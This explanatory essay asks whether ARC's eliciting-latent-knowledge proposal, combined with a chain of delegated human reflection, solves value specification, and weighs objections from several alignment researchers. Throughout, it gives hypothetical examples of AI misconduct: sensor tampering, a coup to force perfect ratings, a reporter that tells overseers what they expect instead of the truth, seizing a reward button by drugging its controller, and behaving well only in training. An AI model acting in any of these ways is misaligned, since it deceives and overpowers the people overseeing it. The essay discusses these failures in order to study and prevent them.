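# Does combining narrow elicitation with idealized reflection solve value specification or only move it?

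## What the proposal asks of the AI and of people

Value specification is the problem of stating what goal an AI system should pursue, precisely enough that a powerful system optimizing for it produces results people would accept. It is part of outer alignment, the search for an objective that would be good to optimize. Getting a trained system to pursue that objective is a further problem.

People care about many things, disagree about some of them and never spell out most of them. An optimizer searches for the outcome that scores highest under the goal as written, and that outcome can lack something nobody thought to mention. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI called Cakey, which is trained by baking cakes and receiving a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious each one is. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance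 state that forces people to rate every cake a 10 forever. If one added a rule against coups, one would then need a rule against drugging the tasters, and so on with no visible end.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, published the report in December 2021. It is mainly about getting honest answers out of an AI, but its appendices sketch a way to give an AI an acceptable goal without listing everything people value. The AI answers plain factual questions honestly. People use the answers to keep themselves safe, and over time they work out for themselves what is good. The AI's goal is whatever they would end up approving. This kind of definition is called indirect normativity. It defines the goal by what people would conclude under stated conditions, without saying in advance what that conclusion is. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the sketch is precise,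 or even that following it would necessarily be desirable. They offer it to show why honest answers to plain questions might be enough.

### The diamond, the camera and the two reporters

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate these predicted videos, for example as good if the diamond is on the pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty. Another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure compares many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video that model rates highest.

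People can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false image, can produce a predicted video that looks just as good as the video from a sequence that stops the thief. This is called sensor tampering, which means making the observations look good without making the world good. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently elaborate plan may defeat any set of sensors, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

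They observe that if the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering, its internal computation must take the tampering into account. In that sense the predictor "knows" about it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a model to report what it knows about the world, including what its human judges cannot observe. In the SmartVault, an extra component called the reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

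The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions whose answers people are sure of. A weak AI runs the vault, and its attempts at tampering are so clumsy that anyone can see them. People label what happened and train the reporter on those labels, hoping that a reporter that gets these cases right will stay honest in the hard ones. This may fail because two quite different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

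To define the two reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depends on which, that can be used to calculate how probable each value is given what has been observed. The two nets have different variables. The predictor might have one for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever sits there, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter that ARC wants, the *direct translator*, finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and sets the human's variable to match. The other, the *human simulator*, uses only the parts of the predictor's net that a person could have seen, namely the opening footage, the actions and the predicted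 closing footage. It then computes what a person who saw all that would believe.

We write z for the predictor's internal state and v for what a person can see. The direct translator answers with a function T(z), and the human simulator with a different function B(v). In training, T(z) = B(v) on every example, because people labelled only cases they understood. The two reporters therefore have the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and the data don't favour either one. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistake. The functions' answers differ only later, when a stronger AI finds a plan that would fool people. T(z) is then "no, the diamond is gone" and B(v) is "yes, it's on the pedestal", and a search that relies on B rewards tampering just as it did before anyone added a reporter.

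In early 2022, ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that for every training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the trained model would give plainly bad answers despite having the knowledge to give better ones. The problem of the two reporters is still open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents, meaning that they could produce any agent that does as well as possible on the training objective. They prove that such a strategy may produce a simulator of the evaluator even if the evaluator never errs during training, provided it would err somewhere outside training. If the evaluator does make errors in training that the agent can learn, every agent that meets their standard of capability is the simulator.

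The word "may" is needed because the theorem gives no probability. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine how an agent arrives at its answers as well as the answers themselves. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. When ARC announced its 2021 report, it named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty, so the theorem covers a version of the problem without that difficulty. Researchers still design methods around the same pair of reporters. For example, the method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conditions a language model during training on how good the oversight is, in the hope that once deployed it will use what it has learned about an ideal evaluator.

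### Which questions the AI has to answer

ARC hopes only for narrow elicitation, which is ELK limited to questions people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. It is less clear whether someone has stolen it if they replace its atoms one at a time with fresh carbon over many years, so a narrow reporter may give any answer. It may also give any answer about whether a strawberry that an AI assembled from scratch is really a strawberry.

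Ambitious elicitation would cover these borderline cases, along with concepts people have never met and hidden influences on a person's own judgement. In the report's example of where narrow elicitation stops, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he replies "7". Tiny machines in his brain, of a sort Alice has never heard of, tipped him towards that number. A narrow reporter may attribute the answer to chance, because Alice had no other explanation in mind. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time her explanation is that Bob once learned this and is recalling it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is producing the word, "he learned it in school" is false, and a narrow reporter must not say it. The reporter need not describe the machine, and "something beyond your ken" would be enough.

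Narrow honesty protects the explanations people already have. Christiano and colleagues expect that the training methods they explore could not achieve the ambitious kind, which is why it matters so much whether the narrow kind is enough.

The question people would most like to ask, "How good are the consequences of this action?", is far outside the scope of narrow elicitation, in Christiano and colleagues' view. Two people could know every relevant fact about a future and still disagree about how good it is, so knowing the facts does not make the answer unambiguous. Judging distant futures may also take ideas nobody has yet. In the report's example, people deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might need concepts, and a clarity about concepts, that they currently lack. A narrow reporter could not even explain the relevant facts to them.

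The direct translator can report on the diamond because the predictor had to keep track of it to predict the video correctly. It is much less clear that a predictor has to keep track of goodness to predict anything correctly. It would certainly have to model what people *call* good, but a reporter that read this off would be a human simulator, giving people their own opinion of what they saw. Someone who thinks there are moral facts, and that a good enough predictor would come to represent them, can reject this argument, but that is a large question to have to settle before training a reporter.

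Narrow elicitation is left with only mundane questions, such as whether people are alive, whether they have eaten, and whether the person on camera is the one who was there yesterday. The proposal suggests that answering these is enough. The SmartVault's owner needs the AI to keep the diamond where it is, not to understand why diamonds are worth having. Similarly, an AI could keep people safe, give them room to grow wiser, and leave them to decide what they want.

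### The chain of delegates

A proposal to leave the question to future people must also include a way for the AI to decide how to act today, before those people exist. ARC has a procedure for this, which can be called the delegation chain.

The proposal begins with a person as she is now, H₀, and with something she is competent to judge, the next 24 hours. The AI, which the report calls M, is weighing many possible actions, each of which leads to its own predicted world. Most of these worlds contain a version of her who is a day older. In one, M locked the door overnight, and in another it didn't. She can use the reporter to ask M about each of these people, and she may learn that one missed a meal and the other was fed. She then decides which of them she would rather hand her decisions to. Christiano and colleagues call this judgement "local" because she looks at what happened to each candidate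 and decides how much she likes it, without trying to calculate what either choice would mean for the world in a thousand years.

Her default choice is some near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who are very like her. She can pick someone else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, and she can even pick a machine. Call her choice H₁. H₁ then chooses from the same pool of people in the same set of worlds, again with the help of questions to M. Because H₁ lives in the future, M predicts what H₁ would say. H₁ chooses H₂, H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time. If things go well, later delegates have had more time to learn and think, and eventually one of them has views about the far future that deserve attention. M takes the action it predicts this last delegate would like best.

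As a recursion, let A be the set of actions M is considering and P the set of all the people in all the worlds those actions might lead to. Let T(g, h) stand for how much a person g, having put her questions to M, would trust h to decide in her place, and V(h, a) for how much h would like action a. Then:

H₀ = the person today

Hₙ₊₁ = the h in P for which T(Hₙ, h) is greatest

chosen action = the a in A for which V(H_N, a) is greatest, where H_N is the last delegate

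Nearly all of the procedure happens in the middle line, which contains no judgements about the long-run future. Those enter only through V, once, at the end. ELK supplies the facts on which each T rests. Everything else in the recursion is either somebody's preference or M's prediction of one, and M computes the whole recursion before acting.

That is the version for a simple world without chance. In a world with chance nobody can select a single successor, only a spread of possible ones, so each step has to choose a probability distribution:

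Dₙ₊₁ = the D for which the average of T(h, D), with h drawn at random from Dₙ, is greatest

Averaging over people who disagree raises questions about how to weigh them against one another, which Christiano and colleagues consider difficult but solvable. A delegate may also be hungry in a world where M can no longer get her dinner, and wish M had acted differently the day before. M should use that information now, but the simple recursion has no way to include it. M must also handle questions like "What would I say next week if you did this today and that tomorrow?" Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether that is a reasonable demand, but they argue that anything that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly. In a fuller version, every delegate would also have a say about the world itself, so choosing people and choosing outcomes would happen side by side.

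Christiano and colleagues accept that M could not predict in any detail the opinions of people thousands of steps away, but they argue that it doesn't have to. Whatever those people come to value, they will be unhappy to find themselves powerless. M can therefore concentrate on keeping people safe and gathering flexible influence (money, resources, freedom to act) that they can use once they know what they want. An AI with bad goals would have to reason in much the same way about resources for future copies of itself. If M is as capable as that rival, the only extra thing it must do is understand what people mean by "safe" and how they would like to change.

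The last line of the recursion scores an action rather than a world. Christiano explains the difference in *Indirect decision theory*, a piece from his blog on AI control that appears on Arbital. The value of a world w can be defined as "how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection", and the value of an action a can be defined in the same words. He thinks the second may be easier, because worlds are enormous and a person might have to become someone very different before she could evaluate one, whereas actions are more familiar. Evaluating actions does require the reflection to be good enough to work out what an action leads to. He does not think this is a demanding requirement, since the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI it guides, and a consequence that the AI cannot foresee would not affect its choice anyway.

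Idealized reflection here means deliberation under favourable conditions, with a verdict that people agree to treat as authoritative about values. Christiano had already proposed a version of indirect normativity in 2012. The delegation chain is an attempt to describe this reflection concretely, as people living their lives and deciding each day whom to trust next.

### Four assumptions

Christiano and colleagues list what has to hold for the last delegate's verdict to be a reasonable thing to optimize:

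1. It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain flexible influence and keep options open.
2. It is acceptable for AI systems mostly to wait until future people have worked out what is good. In the meantime they do "just the basics", as present moral views define them, and the basics don't get in the way of acquiring resources or keeping people safe.
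3. The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say, at least as complex as the reasoning in the report itself.
4. The people in the chain are basically reasonable, and can also reason about their situation at least that well.

Christiano calls the first two together "strategy stealing". Roughly, an AI working for people could gain influence over the future in any way that an AI with bad goals could, and hold that influence for them until they decide.

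The assumption that people are easy to keep safe is empirical and could be false, for example if protecting human bodies makes an AI much slower than rivals that don't protect them. The assumption about the AI's reasoning looks the most likely of the four to hold. M is assumed to be capable enough to run the SmartVault or something far larger, so it should be able to follow an argument about what people want.

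Whether waiting is acceptable is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks that an enormous amount of suffering is happening now, and that present moral views fail to account for it, will not agree that the AI should do the basics and leave the rest for later. The assumption that people are reasonable is also vague. The only standard the report gives is one of reasoning, and a cruel person could meet it. If "reasonable" is meant to exclude cruelty, the term relies on unstated ethical assumptions.

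### Three tests for a hidden difficulty

The proposal reduces one problem, saying what is good, to several that look easier: getting honest reports, keeping people safe, and letting them choose successors. A reduction can make a problem smaller, or it can carry the original difficulty over into the wording of the new problems. Three tests help to tell which has happened. They come from neither ARC nor its critics, but the SmartVault and its reporters already provide an example of failing each one.

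A subproblem falls outside narrow elicitation if stating it requires a value judgement that nobody can yet make. "How good is this future?" requires such a judgement, while "Is the diamond in the room?" does not. A subproblem can still rely on value judgements that people already make easily, such as that a starving person is not safe. It would therefore be unfair to fail the proposal merely because a word in it has some moral content.

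The human simulator is right whenever the owner could have seen the truth without help, but it goes wrong once a plan is good enough to fool the owner, which is when people need the check. Success in the easy cases is some evidence about the hard ones, but how much depends on why the check succeeded.

*Can an optimizer exploit what the definition leaves open?* Loosely defined words do little harm in everyday language because hardly anyone searches millions of plans for one that satisfies the word but defeats its purpose, but the SmartVault's search procedure does. Its owner rated videos without saying anything about what happened outside the frame, so the highest-rated plans could include ones that did damage there.

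A subproblem can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Stating that a woman has eaten, slept and come home unhurt takes no moral philosophy, and a working reporter could confirm these facts even when she could not. But an AI's plan might keep them all true and still change what she will want in five years, through an advertisement she happened to watch that afternoon.

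## The objection that value specification returns in the definitions

Critics suspect that the instruction "keep people safe until they have worked out what they want" is short only because its words contain everything a full list of human values would. People conflate several claims under this suspicion. One is that ordinary words like "safe" depend on many unstated conditions, which a strong optimizer will violate. Another is that an AI may contain the right concept while its builders cannot point to it, or cannot extend it to situations nobody has met. A third is that an AI that answers honestly will stop doing so as it grows more capable. Answering one of these claims may not answer the others.

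### Conditions nobody thought to state

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of the argument about unstated conditions in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair cannot reach his elderly mother, who is inside a burning building. He owns an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine in it that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. He can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads has a reset probability of 99% and tails of 1%, the pump keeps one in a hundred of the futures with heads and ninety-nine in a hundred of those with tails, so a fair coin lands tails at odds of 99 to 1. In general,

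P′(o) ∝ P(o) × (1 − r(o))

where P(o) is how likely the outcome o was anyway, r(o) is its reset probability, and P′(o) is how likely it is once the pump is running.

The pump can't process English, so the man holds up a photograph for its scanners to identify his mother, and he makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a Regret Button, and every wish automatically steers away from futures in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills the man before he can press it.

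The man could foresee his mother's death and didn't want it, so he tried to forbid the event leading up to it. To be safe, he would have to do the same for every possible path through time. He also cares about more than her survival. He would prefer that she not be burned or traumatised, and that the family dog survive, though he would accept its death. At some point he would have to decide whether a frozen head is a person. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

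Commenters on the essay have objected that the pump isn't a malicious genie, because it only selects among futures that physics already makes likely or unlikely. The formula shows how far this objection holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescue by firefighters is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws the mother clear. If the wish accepts all futures in which she ends up outside equally, and no others, that ratio doesn't change and firefighters almost certainly rescue her. Now suppose the wish accepts the explosion a million times as readily because it carries her further. The explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue, so she very likely dies, even though both wishes leave out the same requirement that she be alive. An incomplete wish is more dangerous the harder something searches for the outcome that best satisfies it.

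ARC's proposal involves very strong optimization. Each step of its recursion picks the highest-scoring option, so an odd plan gets no penalty for being very unlikely to arise by chance. Christiano and colleagues list milder optimization among the topics their work on ELK does not cover.

Suppose M's goal contained a written definition of "safe". If the definition requires only that a person's heart is beating and her body is uninjured, M can sedate her and keep her in a sealed room. If she must also be awake and free to walk about, M can clear her town of everything that might hurt her, including her neighbours. If she must also have company, M can choose who she sees. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the definition will still fail however many clauses are added.

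The delegation chain contains no such definition, though. H₀ looks at particular people in predicted worlds and finds out what happened to them. She doesn't need to have anticipated the sealed room, because when she learns that one candidate spent the day in it, she will choose a different candidate. The man with the pump has to record his judgements before he knows which futures they will apply to, whereas H₀ judges each future after M has predicted it. M also cannot silence her as the beam silenced the man, because she judges the prediction today, before anything has happened to her.

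Her judgment of a candidate still depends on what she knows to ask. With millions of candidates to choose from, her favourite may well be someone who has eaten, slept and stayed cheerful but has lost something H₀ never thought to ask about. The unstated conditions have then moved from the definition of "safe" to the list of questions.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that two powerful AI systems could debate which candidate H₀ should prefer, each supporting its predictions with questions that the reporter answers. A debater with a reason to find fault would presumably mention the sedative. They also suggest that H₀ could choose a probability distribution over candidates instead of a single favourite if she suspects that whoever she picks is unusually likely to choose badly. Nobody knows how well either method would work against a strong optimizer. But H₀ only has to recognise what she would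 object to in one day of one person's life, once somebody has told her about it, which is far less demanding than Yudkowsky's "entire human morality".

### Teaching the word by example

Someone who gives up on written definitions may try examples instead. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

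Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answered that an AI can tell two things apart without knowing which of them counts. It could see that a molecular smiley face is not a human face. But a human face with half of it burned away also differs from the faces in the training set, and its smile should still count, so noticing that a case is unusual doesn't determine whether to include it.

He also illustrates how little the examples determine. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept here is a way of sorting all of them into positive and negative, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. An enormous number of these fit any realistic training set. If the positive examples are three smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car, one concept that fits accepts the molecular smiley face and another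 rejects it. Which one the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

So far this is like the case of the two reporters, which also agree on every training example and give different answers later. But in the SmartVault, the diamond's location is a fact, and the direct translator's answer is correct whatever the owner wants. Yudkowsky argues that the boundary of "smile" is different, because Hibbard rejects the molecular version only because he doesn't want an AI to make it. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Where the boundary falls therefore depends on the person's purpose, which comes from their values.

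If "safe" and "human" have boundaries of this sort, they fall outside narrow elicitation. Yudkowsky's example of Terri Schiavo suggests that they sometimes do. Schiavo was a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Suppose an AI were trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece and then asked whether switching off her life support would be murder. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that bear on her case did not influence the labels, and the examples do not contain the answer even implicitly.

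Christiano and colleagues want to avoid borderline cases. They argue that in a world that is going well, people are clearly alive, healthy and happy, and that if this has become unclear, something has already gone wrong. An AI therefore doesn't need the right answer in ambiguous cases, as long as people can recognise the clear ones. ARC hopes to recognise them by asking why a person looks as she does, rather than what makes her a person.

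This is a good reply to the molecular smiley face. An AI has to go to great lengths to produce one, and nobody loses anything if it is forbidden to try. The reply works less well for Schiavo, because her case arose from ordinary medicine. An AI that looks after people will meet borderline cases like hers and cannot avoid them. The proposal's assumption about "the basics" covers such cases only in that M would follow present moral views, which were what her family was fighting about. M would do no worse than hospitals and courts do now, but it would still be acting on an answer to a disputed moral question, possibly in a great many hospitals at once.

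Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a smile would be a terrible goal. While the AI was weak, it could only produce smiles by pleasing its programmers, so the goal would seem to work. Once it was strong enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. ARC asks much less of "safe" than Hibbard asked of "smile". Safety is only meant to keep people in a condition to choose, and someone who dislikes the conditions that count as safe can refuse to hand her decisions to the person living in them.

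### A concept the AI has but nobody can point to

*The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020) describes an AI that tries to learn what someone values by showing her pictures from various possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, it probably won't draw her attention to it, and she will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few of the pictures show mass graves, she will rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

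To say exactly what has gone wrong, Wentworth models the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal network in her head, much like the Bayes nets that ARC uses. She chooses her action A to maximize

E[u(X) | do(A)]

which is the value she expects, by her own lights, if she does A. Here X stands for the variables in her model and u for how much she values each way they could turn out. Almost none of these variables are things she observes. Her eyes receive light, and from the light she infers trees, cars and other people's moods. Such inferred variables are called latent. She wants other people to be happy, not to look happy to her, so u takes the latent variables themselves and not her estimates of them.

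But latent variables belong to a model. If she cares about the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that part of u. An AI that tries to help her can use her model and repeat its mistakes, or use its own better model, in which the things she cares about may not appear at all. The pointers problem is how to say which things in the world, if any, her variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and stresses that the conceptual difficulty is in connecting her variables to the world, not in the values themselves.

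Letting her rank the AI's actions directly would avoid the misleading pictures, but it would work only if she could think through all their effects, her model of the world were accurate enough, and that model could represent the actions at all. A premodern thinker's model, for example, had no variable for genetic engineering. ARC doesn't ask H₀ to do this, because only the last delegate ranks actions.

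The AI also can't read her values off from her behaviour. In Wentworth's example, she may care a great deal about the happiness of people she will never affect, but none of her choices could show it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) distinguishes a person's value function over outcomes, V, from the function V′ that the AI infers from what she does or tells it and then maximizes. Many value functions fit the same limited evidence, so V′ can agree with everything she has done and still differ from V in the outcomes that a powerful AI can reach. The delegation chain reduces the need for V′, because H₀ can answer questions about what she prefers, but the later delegates don't exist yet, so M still has to infer their preferences from evidence about people who do.

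Christiano and colleagues at ARC regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as the one they are working on, translating between the predictor's variables and a person's. They state this difficulty openly rather than hiding it in the word "safe", call it ELK, and ask what would follow if somebody solved it. The difficulty also arises with non-moral words. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), notes that the framing assumes an interest in something like learning a person's values, but the SmartVault's owner needs a pointer even when she only wants to know about a diamond.

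Even with a solution to ELK, some of people's concepts would still be partly mistaken. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that knows about viruses, while its overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a terrorist poisoned all ten, it should say that miasma was not the cause. But Christiano and colleagues would not accept a question about miasma as a serious test of ELK, because the human theory is not detailed enough to give unambiguous answers, and what the AI ought to say would be a philosophical question.

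The questions in the proposal vary in this respect. "Has she eaten?" is like the question about the diamond, while "Is she still the same person, uninfluenced by anything she would object to?" may be closer to a question about miasma. "Is she happy?" seems to fall between them. The proposal is safest where it relies on questions like "Has she eaten?"

### When a familiar concept comes apart

A concept can also work well for centuries and then stop working because people learn more. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering: an idea defined in one imperfect model of the world loses its definite meaning when someone moves to another imperfect model. His example is honour, which people in some times and places treated as a single thing that included personal integrity, reputation, fame, chastity and the privileges of birth. An AI built in such a society to promote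 honour would have no obvious instructions today, when a person can have integrity without privileges, or fame without any of the other qualities.

"Safe" could split into several meanings in the same way. At present, a person is safe if she is alive, unhurt, fed and free to go where she likes, and these conditions usually go together. If doctors could one day restore a body from a stored pattern, or repair a brain in a way that changed its owner's tastes, people might have to choose between the survival of the body, the memories and the character. The current meaning of "safe" would not settle that choice.

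Two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. In one, the AI misunderstands an instruction that is clear to people. For example, when a robot told to stack one block on another flips the first one over instead, anyone can see the mistake. More human feedback can fix this kind of failure. In the other, people themselves don't know how to apply the word. Asking them for more labels only records their confusion, so someone has to decide how the concept should apply.

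Christiano and colleagues explicitly set splintering aside, describing it as in some sense the other half of the problem. As they see it, Armstrong assumes there is already a partial translation between two models, good enough for the questions that narrow elicitation covers, and asks how to extend it. They are trying to find that partial translation.

This admission seems to support the critics, because much of moral reasoning consists of extending old concepts to new circumstances. But although the definition of ELK sets splintering aside, there is still a plan for it, which is that the people in the delegation chain extend the concepts themselves. H₀ never has to say what "safe" will mean in a thousand years, only whom she trusts tomorrow, and that person takes over the concept along with everything else.

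Armstrong recommends something similar. He proposes studying the step from one imperfect model to the next, and thinks it is a mistake to aim for an ideal theory that covers every possible universe. People begin with moral rules of thumb, meet cases that the rules don't fit, and extend the rules. He argues that they have never had a perfect morality to work from but can often recognise an improvement. He would also have an AI become cautious, or ask for help, when its concepts begin to splinter.

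His approach and ARC's both depend on the steps being small. An ordinary day is a small step, but the pool P contains people from every world that M is considering, and some of M's plans could change a person more in a day than most people change in a lifetime. H₀ can refuse to pick anyone who seems strange to her, but only if she notices the strangeness, and a narrow reporter need not tell her about changes for which she has no concept. Splintering is therefore a gap in the proposal, and it is largest where M's plans are most unusual. Whether people extend their concepts well when nobody interferes with them is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as reflecting well.

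### Whether honest answers survive growing capability

In 2022, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reviewed several research programmes, including ARC's, and argued that they miss the hard part of alignment, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly begin to carry over to a wide range of new problems, but that its good behaviour will carry over less well and many of the properties that made it safe will break.

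The worry applies to ELK in several ways. The new abilities may not come from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. Human technology grew through culture rather than genetic change, and an AI might likewise improve by a route its trainers can't correct. Its concepts may also become unreadable. Soares imagines an observer who scans mammals' brains throughout their evolution. The observer has decoded most of the visual cortex, has found the instinct to eat, and plans to teach the animals about genetic fitness once they are clever enough to understand it. Everything looks fine until the animals' abilities take off, when the scans stop making sense. A reporter that could follow an alien mind through such a change might need abilities that humanity will first get from systems that have already gone through it.

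Christiano agreed in the comments that an AI can gain abilities by other routes, and named four. It might run its own internal search for good hypotheses or policies. Patterns of thought might compete inside it, with the most powerful ones winning. It might reason about how to think better, or it might use new algorithms that bring their own alignment problems. He regards some of these as real problems, but none as fatal. He thinks aligning a search inside the model is much like aligning the gradient descent outside it, except that the outer process must also produce an aligned inner one. He also argues that an AI that is aligned when it starts redesigning its own thinking will want to stay aligned, so people can treat it as they treat future generations, who will also have to solve problems that nobody can solve for them today.

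ARC aims to handle unreadable concepts by keeping the reporter up to date as the model changes. Christiano pictures a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. He took Soares to be saying only that ELK might be unsolvable. He wanted a description of a particular computation that an AI might perform, for which the reporter's answers stop being accurate. When he goes through such computations himself, he doesn't find a decisive obstacle.

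Wentworth, on the other side, suspected ARC of assuming that the difficulty never lies in finding the right concrete statement of the problem, and so of failing automatically whenever it does. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he means that a critic should be able to show the difficulty in some example, which needn't be formal. He compared the dispute to one between a cryptographer trying to stop an eavesdropper from impersonating both parties and a sceptic who tells her that the real problem is that security is hard.

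Christiano has the stronger position on research method, because researchers can't work on a warning that never comes with an example. But the warning could still be right, since humans would struggle to produce an example in advance for a system whose thinking they can't follow. Some concrete failures also don't require a sharp turn. For instance, the theorem by Friedl and colleagues about simulators of the evaluator requires only an evaluator who would make mistakes somewhere outside training.

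Soares's criticism is more about whether ELK can be solved, and stay solved, than about value specification. Even if ARC had a perfect definition of "safe", the reporter might start giving false answers about who is safe as M grew stronger. A reporter that stayed honest forever would remove Soares's worry but would not solve the problem of the questions that H₀ doesn't think to ask. Soares makes roughly the same distinction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he describes the hard parts as much more technical than moral, and considers it harder to aim a very capable AI at anything at all than to decide where to aim it.

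Capability does matter to specification in one respect. A stronger M can consider more plans and stranger ones. Even with a perfectly honest reporter, the pool from which H₀ chooses will then contain more people who pass every question she asks but are still in a bad state.

### Whether language models already understand the words

Yudkowsky wrote about the Outcome Pump long before computers could respond sensibly to a description of a burning building. Current language models can easily infer that someone who asks for help getting his mother out of a fire wants her to survive. This raises the question of whether that ability solves the problem.

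Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that language models' ability to judge outcomes solves much of the value specification problem. His example came from a 2017 talk by Soares about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. The broom's goal covers only the cauldron and omits everything else the apprentice cares about. Barnett read MIRI's writers as saying that it would be very difficult to supply a function that includes the rest. But GPT-4, he argued, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and people could query it at any time. He therefore thought MIRI should admit that this part of alignment had turned out easier than it had expected. He did not claim that alignment was solved, because he thought the hard part was getting a trained system to adopt the right goal, and he said that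 problem was still open.

The writers he criticised denied having made the argument. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not about what a superintelligence could understand. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, had drawn the same distinction in 2013 with the example of a genie who knows what you meant but doesn't care. Soares's remark about aiming fits this position, since an AI that knows where the target is may still be aimed somewhere else.

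Yudkowsky has also considered a hypothetical black box that judges outcomes perfectly. In his view, it would neither simplify the values nor put them inside the AI. An AI cannot be connected to an abstract function, so something physical has to deliver the verdict, perhaps a person pressing a button. An AI that studies what controls the button will discover that it can gain control by drugging the person or by building a robot to take the button away.

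Barnett's evidence helps ARC, because language models are good at supplying the unstated conditions in "keep her safe." Nobody has to write down that a sedated woman in a sealed room is a bad result, because a model will identify it as one when given the description. A model could also suggest questions that H₀ had overlooked, which makes ARC's idea of AI debaters more plausible than it was in 2021. The hidden-complexity objection is therefore much weaker as an argument that people must state every condition themselves.

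A model that understands the word "safe" still judges only the description it is given. If the description says the woman is at home and well fed, the model will call her safe, and that will be right about the description even if the woman is really a film of somebody else. ELK is supposed to supply true descriptions, which understanding "safe" doesn't do. That understanding isn't even evidence that the model would apply the word correctly to its own private predictions. In the SmartVault example, both reporters understand the word "diamond" perfectly, but only one reports what the model predicts about the diamond.

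Barnett's evidence also comes from ordinary cases that nobody designed to fool the model. A search through millions of plans for the one a language model rates highest may find plans that it rates wrongly, just as the SmartVault's search finds videos that its owner rates wrongly. GPT-4's good judgement about floods and cauldrons is little evidence of how well it would judge plans found by such a search.

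Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding and wanting concerns a later stage of ARC's plan. Once people have scored many predicted futures, ARC would train a reward model on the scores and use it to train the AI that acts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this last step could produce a system that behaves well in training and catastrophically afterwards, even if everyone carried out the plan perfectly. That would be a failure to get the AI to pursue the goal, and would not show that the goal was stated badly.

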